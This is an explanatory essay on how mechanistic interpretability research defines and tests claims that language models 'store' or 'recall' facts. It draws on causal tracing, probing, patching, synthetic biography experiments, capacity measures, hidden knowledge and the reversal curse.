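# What "stored", "localized", "site" and "recall" mean in claims about where language models keep knowledge

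## Facts in language models and what an operational definition is

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit a very large body of text, and the model learns many facts in the process. After the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a good model puts most of its probability on "Seattle". The model learned that fact in training, so it has to be somewhere in the numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have tried to find where.

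In the best-known study of where language models keep facts, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues concluded that one type of component, the MLP layer, has an important role in storing facts, chiefly in the middle of the network. Later papers often state this conclusion more strongly. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that factual knowledge "is stored in the MLPs of middle layers". *Moir* (2026) reports a similar experiment on six models and uses the phrase "highly localized factual storage". Other papers refer to the "site" of a fact, or to its "recall". Papers base these words on different experiments, so two papers can use the same word for quite different findings.

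Most of this work concerns facts that can be written as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model must supply the object. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) attributes the focus on triples to their convenience, since they offer a clear thing to change, a target output and established metrics. Triples leave out most of what people ordinarily call knowledge, such as how to do long division. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) describe triples as a basic form of factual knowledge and warn that other forms may behave differently.

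### One prompt through a transformer

These models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. Hase and colleagues show the Space Needle prompt as nine tokens: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "the", "city", "of". Each token starts out as a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and the nine vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model used in most of Hase and colleagues' experiments, has 28 layers.

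Every layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text. Each of its several attention heads computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then copies a weighted mixture of the information at those positions to the current one. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; some papers say "feed-forward layer") processes one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a first matrix and puts each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function. This gives the activations of the layer's neurons, which it then multiplies by a second matrix. Each neuron's activation scales one fixed vector in the second matrix, and the sum of the scaled vectors is the MLP layer's output.

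In the Space Needle example, the name ends at the token "le", but the model has to produce the answer at the last token, "of". Only attention can carry information from "le" to "of", because MLP layers do not move information between tokens.

Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Both add to it. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, with *i* for the position and *l* for the layer:

h_i^(l) = h_i^(l−1) + a_i^(l) + m_i^(l)

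Here *h* is the vector at that position after that layer, *a* is what attention adds and *m* is what the MLP layer adds. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For the Space Needle prompt, Hase and colleagues report a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle".

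The final vector is a sum, so its score for "Seattle" splits into a contribution from each head and each MLP layer (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The fact is not necessarily located where the largest term is, because each term depends on the sum that earlier layers have built up. A layer that adds almost nothing to the score directly may still have added information that a later layer used.

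### Weights and activations

A transformer's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets. They include the matrices in the attention and MLP layers, the embeddings, and the unembedding matrix, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a particular prompt, so they vary with the prompt. For a nine-token prompt, GPT-J, which has 28 layers, computes 252 residual-stream vectors, one per token at each layer.

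"Where a fact is" can refer to activations or to weights, and the two are located differently. An activation belongs to a layer and a token position in a given prompt, for example layer 6 at "le". A weight matrix belongs only to a layer, because the model applies the same matrix at every position of every prompt. In one sense the fact must be in the weights, since only they remain between prompts. But many of the experiments measure activations, so a conclusion about weights needs a further step.

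Meng and colleagues first intervened on activations, then openly moved to weights, running separate experiments with an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to study how the weights hold facts. Hase and colleagues later argued that the first procedure shows where a model's representations carry the information during a run, while the second shows where best to intervene to change the facts it expresses. The phrase from *Moir* blurs this distinction, because it uses "storage", which is most naturally a claim about weights, to describe an experiment that restored activations.

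### Reading out, removing and swapping

The least invasive tests leave the model's computation unchanged. In probing, a researcher collects activations from one layer over many prompts, trains a small classifier to predict some property from them (say, which city a landmark is in), and checks its accuracy on prompts held back from training. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and lists the top-scoring tokens. An accurate probe is evidence that the information is present in a form that a classifier can extract, but not that the model uses it, as Ferrando and colleagues stress. A probe may also have learned the task by itself, so careful studies compare it with a control probe trained on randomized data. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit the probing work of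 2016 to 2019 with a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but urge caution about what its presence implies.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. The crudest version replaces the component's activations with zeros. Another replaces them with their average over many prompts, on the reasoning that zero has no special meaning to the network. Both can put the model into states that never arise in normal use, and the damage may then come more from the unusual state than from the missing component. Ablation alone also doesn't show which information a component handles. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that "The Colosseum is in" indicates that the text is English, that it concerns the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Zeroing a component that handles any of these could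 stop the model from answering "Rome". To tie the fact to that component, researchers also have to check specificity, meaning that other behaviours stay unaffected.

Activation patching avoids some of this by swapping activations between runs. The researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activations at one place in the model with the saved ones. The researcher measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats the procedure for every place of interest. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so the shift picks out parts that deal with the landmark. If the saved activations came from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, the same procedure would pick out parts that deal with language. A patching result therefore always concerns the difference between two particular inputs. Causal tracing,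 the method behind Meng and colleagues' result, is a form of patching that makes its second input by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. In the Space Needle example, the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can run in either direction. Copying a part's corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the part is necessary, which it is if the behaviour is lost. Copying its clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether the part is sufficient, which it is if the behaviour returns. Neither result implies the other.

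Suppose that attention head A carries the information behind "Seattle" to the last position, and that head B is a backup that takes over when A fails. If we knock out A, the model still answers "Seattle", so A is not necessary. If we instead corrupt the subject so that neither head carries anything useful, and then restore A alone, the answer returns, so A is sufficient. Now suppose that A and B each carry half of what the later layers need. Knocking out A removes the answer, and restoring A alone does not bring it back, so A is necessary but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the first arrangement as an OR gate and the second as an AND gate.

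Researchers have found backups in a real model completing sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". After they ablated a head that normally supplies "Mary", another head started supplying it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. An ablation would then reveal only about 30% of what the original part does.

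Sufficiency tests can also mislead, because a place can pass one when information merely runs through it, wherever that information originated. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a tiny network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's activation alone brings "Prize" back, but only because that activation already includes the information the head copied.

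### Operational definitions and construct validity

An operational definition fixes a word's meaning by the procedure used to measure it. The idea goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. At those pressures all the existing gauges broke down, and he had to work out what "pressure" meant when there was no accepted way to measure it.

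Bridgman's main example was length, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). For objects of roughly human size, length is what a ruler gives. A ruler can't reach the moon, so astronomers time a light signal there and back. Distances beyond the solar system need longer chains of inference. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman took the strict position that different sets of operations define different concepts and should have different names. As a practical exception, he allowed two procedures to share a name if their results agree, within experimental error, wherever both apply.

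Researchers can check that condition for facts in language models by running the various tests on the same fact in the same model. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the condition fails. In GPT2-XL, an older model that is still common in this research, causal tracing placed "Seattle" at layer 18 for the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 14 for "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". But a readout of the top-scoring tokens at each layer already had "Seattle" in the top ten at layers 3 and 2 respectively. These are two hand-picked prompts, and the early readout may be partly due to the word "downtown", which often precedes city names. Still, by Bridgman's standard, these results do not justify giving the two procedures the same name.

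Few philosophers now accept the strict position that a word means only the procedure used to measure it. On that view, the procedure is correct by definition and nobody can ask whether it is any good. The philosopher Carl Hempel also objected that a new concept for every method of measurement would leave science with too many separate concepts to manage. By the 1950s, psychologists had moved to a milder use, in which an operational definition provisionally sets out what the researcher will count as evidence and leaves open whether that evidence captures the notion people had in mind. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) defines construct validity as whether an operational definition measures what its users intend it to measure.

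The classic treatment is by Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Describing the experiment is enough to support the correlation, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety needs other evidence, because the test might just as well measure academic ambition. In their example, the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, describe the underlying logic as a network of expectations about what a measure should correlate with and what it should be distinct from.

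The same distinction applies to claims about facts in models. "Restoring the activations at layer 6 brings back the answer" is like the bare correlation, while "Layer 6 stores the fact" is like the claim about anxiety and leads readers to expect things that the patching experiment did not test. For instance, if "stores" has its ordinary meaning, destroying the store should remove the fact, and rewriting its contents should change the fact.

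Layer 6 is a realistic case, since it is the layer that ROME edits by default in GPT-J. A researcher who writes that the Space Needle fact "is stored in layer 6" could be reporting any of at least four results:

- A probe can read "Seattle" from the activations at layer 6.
- Zeroing the output of the MLP layer at layer 6 makes "Seattle" improbable.
- Restoring clean activations at layer 6, in a run with a corrupted subject, makes "Seattle" probable again.
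- Changing the MLP weights at layer 6 makes the model name a different city, such as Paris.

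## What "stored" means

Researchers have at least four ways of testing whether a model's weights store a fact. They check whether the model can reproduce the text that contained the fact, whether it can answer questions about the fact, whether a weight matrix behaves like a lookup table, or how many bits of information the weights hold in total. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, as experiments with facts about invented people show.

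### Reproducing a text and answering questions about it

Nobody knows exactly what text is in the training data of a model trained on the internet. If the model gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace correctly, it may have learned the fact from a biography or from the same question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training models from scratch on their biographies. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A program picked the attributes at random, except for the work city, which is always where the employer has its headquarters. It then generated a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied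 communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

In the basic version, each person has one biography and the six sentences always come in the same order. A model trained on these biographies learned them almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the model, training it further to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people. When they tested it on the other half, whose biographies it had also learned, it got 9.7% of the answers right. It did best on birth dates (33%), which come straight after the name in every biography. A model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way after 1,350 passes over the biographies.

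Two changes to the training data removed most of the failure. Mixing the questions about half of the people into training from the start raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%. With this training, the model learned the answers from the questions first and only later connected them with the biographies, which Allen-Zhu and Li compare to students who study to pass the test. Rewriting the biographies, with five versions per person that were worded differently and had their sentences shuffled, raised accuracy after the same fine-tuning to 96.6%. Five rewordings without the shuffling gave only 41%.

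To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li probed for each attribute at several points in a biography. In the basic model, a probe for the employer was about 2% accurate until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. In the model trained on five shuffled versions, probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. The basic model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding sentences, as in "born on October 2, 1996 and went to MIT, so works for Meta". A question that gives only the person's name leaves those sentences out.

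The basic model's weights store Anya Forger's employer if storage means that the model can reproduce the training text, but not if it means that the model can answer a question after fine-tuning. Many readers will prefer the second test because it is closer to what people mean by knowing a fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) similarly define knowledge as information about the training data "abstracted from the specific form in which it was encountered". They test for it without fine-tuning, by having the model complete biographies of people it saw in training, in wordings it has not seen for those people.

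Both tests have problems. Reproduction can overstate what the weights hold about a text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that people can coerce a model into producing almost any string, and a model can complete a sum correctly without having seen it. Their measure compares the bits needed to encode a text with and without the trained model, and discounts whatever a good general model of the data would also predict.

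Question answering can't test storage separately from retrieval. Zucchet and colleagues observed that a model's performance went through a long plateau before it learned facts about individuals. The plateau disappeared when they retrained the model using attention patterns from later in training. A model can evidently lack facts because it has not yet developed the attention needed to learn and retrieve them. Question-answering accuracy also depends on what else is in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Probing results suggest that the extra data changed how the model encoded the original people, linking their attributes more directly to their names.

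### A matrix that works as a key-value memory

Neither test refers to any particular part of the model. The claim that MLP layers are where facts are stored owes much to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write an MLP layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the vector coming into the layer, K and V are its two weight matrices and f is the nonlinear function between them. Each row of K is a "key" and the matching row of V is its "value". The better x matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to its output. This much is algebra and would be true of an untrained network too, so the interesting question is what the keys and values contain after training.

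Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model that has 65,536 keys and was trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly, and gave them to graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows.

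They multiplied each value by the model's output embeddings to see which token it promoted most, then compared that token with the word that followed the text that best activated the value's key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and matched up to 3.5% of the time in the upper layers. Random guessing would give 0.0004%, so keys and values are related, but far less closely than one would expect in a lookup table. A typical input also activates hundreds of keys in a layer. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it.

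None of these experiments tested a fact triple. "Texts about television shows" is a pattern in the input, and a value that promotes a likely next word is very different from a stored fact about the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues later applied the key-value idea to facts when they designed ROME, and some recent papers treat that application as settled. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), which gives a formula for building MLP layers that store facts efficiently, opens by stating that earlier work has shown that factual knowledge resides in MLP layers. *The AI Hippocampus*, a survey from the same year, still lists storage in attention as a competing hypothesis.

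The key-value form also isn't special to MLP layers. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, can be written as a key-value system over its training examples. Attention contains linear layers too, so a matrix isn't the store of facts just because it can be described this way.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, found a case where the key-value reading is wrong. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject's embedding came to contain a blend of all its attributes, and the MLP layer selected the one the relation called for. To test this, they froze the trained model, made up a new set of facts and calculated new subject embeddings to encode them. With no further training, the frozen MLP layer gave the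 right answer for a substantial share of the new facts, which a table of the old facts could not have done. Their evidence for large pretrained models is only correlational. Probes can read attributes from the activations at a subject's last token, most accurately in the middle and later layers. Large models quite possibly use both mechanisms, and neither set of experiments rules this out.

### How many bits the weights hold

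Choosing one university out of 300 takes about 8.2 bits, because 2 to the power of 8.2 is roughly 300. In a later part of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, use this kind of count to measure how much a model has learned. The attributes of one invented person, plus a pronoun, come to 47.6 bits. Their capacity ratio, in bits per parameter, is

R = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

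Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes and P is the number of parameters. The terms p₁ and p₂ are the model's average losses on names and attributes, which rise as it gives less probability to the right tokens. A model that is certain of every correct attribute has p₂ = 0 and gets credit for all 47.6 bits per person. If it guesses evenly among all the combinations, it gets no credit for attributes.

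When the training data presented each fact 1,000 times, the ratio peaked at about 2 bits per parameter. This held for both deep and shallow models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together.

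Other ways of counting give different constants. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats this and the 2-bit figure as the ends of a range, but *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits for its family of transformers learning random labels. The 2-bit figure is best understood as specific to a kind of fact, model and training.

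Whatever the right number of bits per parameter is, it doesn't show where the model keeps any one fact. The numerator is the total information the model has learned, measured from its output probabilities, and the denominator is its total number of parameters. Two models could store the same facts in different places and have the same ratio. Allen-Zhu and Li also removed all the MLP layers from their models. With 1,000 exposures per fact, these attention-only models still reached about 2 bits per parameter, though with 100 exposures the ratio fell by a factor of more than 1.5. So attention layers can store facts when a model has no MLP layers, but this result doesn't show whether they do so when it has both.

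Capacity doesn't guarantee that the facts are usable either. Models trained on a single biography per person reached almost the same ratio as models trained on varied ones, but fine-tuning could extract almost nothing from the single-biography models. The failures in the 2023 experiments weren't due to lack of space. The data on 100,000 people, including their names, comes to about 5.8 million bits, which should fit into roughly 3 million parameters, and the smallest model in those experiments had 124 million.

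### Hard cases

A model doesn't need to store Anya Forger's work city separately. Everyone who works for Meta Platforms works in Menlo Park, so a model that stores her employer and the location of Meta's headquarters can give the right answer. Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of this. When they trained a model on biographies that always gave the employer before the work city, probes predicted the city much better once the employer had appeared in the text. A correct answer to "Where did Anya Briar Forger work?" passes the question test whether the model stored the city or derived it. The bit count leaves out work cities because they add no information beyond the employer. Anyone who says that the weights store this fact should explain whether they mean the triple itself or the information needed to derive it.

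Some facts come out only under one kind of prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li describe a model that completes "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly but can't answer a question about his birthplace. Many newer models, which can write out reasoning before they answer, show a less extreme version of this problem. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helps even with simple questions that need no intermediate steps, and produces correct answers that are otherwise practically unreachable. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning recovers 40–65% of the facts that count as encoded on a behavioural definition but that models fail to recall directly, and only 5–15% of facts that are not encoded. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that models don't by default reason in the way that best helps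 them recall facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this. Turning reasoning on doesn't change the weights, so if a fact counts as stored only when the model can state it immediately, the verdict depends on a setting that doesn't affect what the model learned in training.

The hardest case is a fact that researchers can read from a model's activations but that the model never states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this hidden knowledge. For each question, they score a set of correct and incorrect answers and compute the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. They do this with "external" scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, and with an "internal" score from a linear probe on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a higher fraction than every external score.

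They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The internal score did better for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

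One of these questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" close to zero. When Gekhman and colleagues asked the model whether a proposed answer was correct, it gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" 0.98. Only the probe ranked both acceptable answers ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") above all four wrong ones.

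I would not conclude from this that the missing facts are all sitting in the weights waiting for a better prompt.

A probe that picks the right answer from a list shows that the activations distinguish that answer from the alternatives, not that the model can produce it. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) traces models' verdicts through each stage from activations to answer and finds that much of the gap between what probes find and what models answer arises at the last step, where a badly calibrated readout turns a good internal signal into a wrong verdict. On that account, the knowledge isn't hidden. But the finding concerns verdicts, so it doesn't explain why Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" on its own. *LUMOS* (2026) notes that studies of both outputs and activations rarely check what the model saw in training, so they can't easily separate a fact it learned from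 one it worked out.

### A disposition to answer, or a state behind many answers

These cases are hard partly because "stored" can mean two things. It can refer to a disposition, just as a glass is fragile if it would break when struck, whatever its internal structure. In this sense, the weights store the Space Needle's location if the model would output "Seattle" when asked for it. "Stored" can also refer to a distinct state inside the model that causes the answer "Seattle" across many prompts.

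The dispositional reading is easy to test and requires no assumptions about mechanism, but someone has to decide which conditions count. For the Forger biography, the verdict depends on whether the prompt is the preceding text or a question, and reasoning or further fine-tuning can change it again. The reading also can't distinguish a model that has a fact from one that derives it, as with the work city.

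Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a version of the other reading, based on the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. In this account, tacit knowledge lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge, because a programmer can open its database and read the rules. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour happens to fit, and the same behaviour can fit several rules. For example, a network that sorts cats from dogs might fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well. W. V. Quine raised this problem for Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar when he asked how anyone could tell which of several rules that fit a speaker's behaviour was really guiding it.

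Davies's answer is a condition called causal systematicity. Suppose two networks both say "Paris" in response to every prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower. One handles all these prompts through a single shared mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor. The other has memorized each prompt and its answer separately. Only the first meets Davies's condition and so has tacit knowledge of where the tower is. We can distinguish the networks by intervening on them, because changing the shared mechanism changes the answer to every Eiffel Tower prompt, while changing one memorized pair affects only that prompt.

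Davies set two further conditions. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, which is easy to grant for text, and inputs with similar meanings must share some property that sends them to the same mechanism. He thought neural networks fail the second condition, because their internal pattern for a word like "coffee" varies with the context. Budding replies that it is enough for a language model to represent similar inputs by nearby vectors, and so process them in similar ways, even if the patterns are not identical.

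Budding cites the ROME experiments as evidence that real models meet the main condition. After an edit to one fact, the model usually gave the new answer to paraphrased prompts too, and unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, which seems right. Causal systematicity also helps explain the biography experiments. The model trained on single biographies looks like the memorizing network, since it needs a particular run of text to produce the employer. In the model trained on shuffled versions, the attributes are available as soon as the name appears, as one would expect if a common factor were at work, though probes alone can't confirm that one is.

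The main objection to the state reading is that there may be no distinct state to find. Networks often use the same neurons for several unrelated purposes, and different layers can do overlapping work. Budding acknowledges both points, and also that a fact may be spread over several layers, in which case causal tracing would detect only part of it. A model might then answer every question about the Eiffel Tower correctly without a single mechanism behind the answers. The state reading would have the strange implication that this model's weights do not store facts about the tower.

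Hidden knowledge fits neither reading well. Gemma is not disposed to name Volvo Buses as the maker of the B58, although it is disposed to agree when someone suggests it. The probe found a difference in the activations, but nobody has shown that this difference causes any of the model's answers, let alone many of them. Calling the fact "stored" because a probe can detect it therefore gives the word a third meaning, which is about activations.

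## What "recall" means

In the B58 example, Gemma agreed that Volvo Buses makes the vehicle but never offered the name itself. Whether the model "recalls" the fact depends on what the word means. It can mean a score, which researchers get by asking questions about a fact and counting the right answers. It can also mean a process that turns information about the subject into an answer at the last token during a single run of the model. Anyone can compute a score for a commercial model such as GPT-5 by sending it questions. Tracing the process requires access to activations, and researchers have mostly done it on older, smaller models.

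### Recall as a score

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, gives unusually explicit definitions for the first sense. They used an automated pipeline to extract 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and write ten questions about each. They then tested 13 models with and without thinking, meaning reasoning before the answer. Each model answered every question eight times, and another model graded the answers. The grade of a question q is

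g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and non-answers count towards neither. A model *encodes* a fact f if

g(q) > 0.5 for at least one q in E_f

and *knows* it if

g(q) > 0.5 for every q in Q_f.

E_f contains two prompts that resemble the training data. Both begin with the Wikipedia passage, cut off before the answer. One asks the model to continue the text, and the other ends with a question. The models always respond to these without thinking, so that they have less chance to work the answer out. Q_f contains four questions without the passage. Two are direct, with the same answer as the passage prompts, and two are reverse, asking for the other entity. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions, which count towards neither definition. Recall then means knowing a fact that the model encodes.

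One of the facts is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The passage breaks off at "along with bassist". The direct question is who the bassist was, and the reverse question is which band Paterson formed with "three guys from Friends Again".

Suppose a model continues the passage correctly in seven attempts out of eight. Its grade is 0.875, so it encodes the fact, whatever its grade on the other passage prompt. Without the passage, it answers the two direct questions correctly eight and six times, and the two reverse questions five and four times. The last grade is 0.5, and the threshold requires more than 0.5, so the model does not know the fact. One more correct answer to that question would have made this direct recall. If the model scores above 0.5 on all four questions with thinking, the profile is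 recall with thinking. Otherwise it is recall failure. A model that fails both passage prompts has an encoding failure, unless it can answer all four questions with thinking. Calderon and colleagues call that exception inference without encoding, because the model may have derived the answer from other facts.

| Profile | Passage prompts passed | All four questions passed | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
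|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | At least one | Without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | At least one | Only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | At least one | Never | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Inference without encoding | None | Only with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | None | Never | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they fail to recall 25–33%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models encode most of the facts and that their bottleneck is recall.

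### How much of the gap comes from the rule

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two prompts, but as known only if it passes all four of another set, so some gap would appear even if nothing were wrong with recall. A model with a 90% chance of passing any question about any fact, independently of the others and whether or not it sees the passage, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66%. GPT-5's figures, 95% and 62%, are not far from that. Real questions about the same fact are not independent, so the example exaggerates the effect, but it shows that the two percentages are not enough to establish a recall problem.

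GPT-5 passes both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, both reverse questions for 74%, and all four for about 65% (61.6 divided by 95.3). If knowing a fact required passing only the direct questions, the shortfall would be about 17% of encoded facts instead of 35%, so about half of the gap depends on the decision to require both directions. The same figures imply that GPT-5 passes both questions in at least one direction for about 92% of encoded facts, so the failures in the two directions overlap little.

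The other half is harder to explain away, because the direct questions have the same answers as the passage prompts and the model fails them without the passage. The passage could also make some answers easier to guess, although the pipeline was designed to exclude guessable ones.

Requiring two phrasings probably matters less. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions worded like Wikipedia and more natural ones. But these tests compare overall success rates, so they would miss a model that fails one wording on some facts and the other wording on an equal number of different facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that when a prompt contradicts what a model has memorized, phrasing can substantially change how much the model relies on its memory.

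Some evidence suggests that the encoding test picks out a real difference. Thinking recovers 40–65% of the encoded facts that models fail to recall directly, but far fewer of the facts they don't encode. However, a model may have missed only one of four questions about an encoded fact, which would leave thinking less to correct.

Other scores would move the boundary again. In their study of reasoning, Gekhman and colleagues use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, for k up to 100. A model that names the bassist once in a hundred attempts gets credit at k = 100, but falls far short of knowing the fact under the four-question rule.

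### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues studied the difficulty with reverse questions by fine-tuning GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They used 30 facts for each word order and 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description first, the model supplied the name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, the model supplied the description for a name 50.0% of the time but never the name for a description, and it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one.

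Models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the problem lies in what they learn from training. The problem also seems to affect recall of real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities and got correct answers 79% of the time. Given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The model could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, so this is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment.

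The reversal curse depends on how a model is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, was about 80% accurate at giving descriptions for names, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues got much better results on reversal tasks by also training models on reversed text. Thinking also narrows GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions, from nine percentage points to two.

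GPT-4 can name Tom Cruise's mother, but it can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Whether it recalls the fact depends on whether "recall" means answering only in the direction the model learned or in both directions. A fact triple obscures this distinction because (Tom Cruise, has mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) is the same triple whichever name the question supplies.

### Recognizing an answer

In experiments on human memory, recall means producing something, and recognition means identifying it when it is shown. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (Orhan, 2023) tests the two separately. After training a model on new sentences, Orhan counted a sentence as recognized if the model predicted it better than a similar sentence it had not seen. For recall, the model had to complete the sentence from its first half. Across 19 models, one exposure was generally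 enough for almost perfect recognition, while most models needed three for almost perfect recall. Recall also faded faster when training continued on other text.

Multiple-choice questions seem to test recognition, and Calderon and colleagues use them that way. Reverse questions in this format were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. The researchers infer that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

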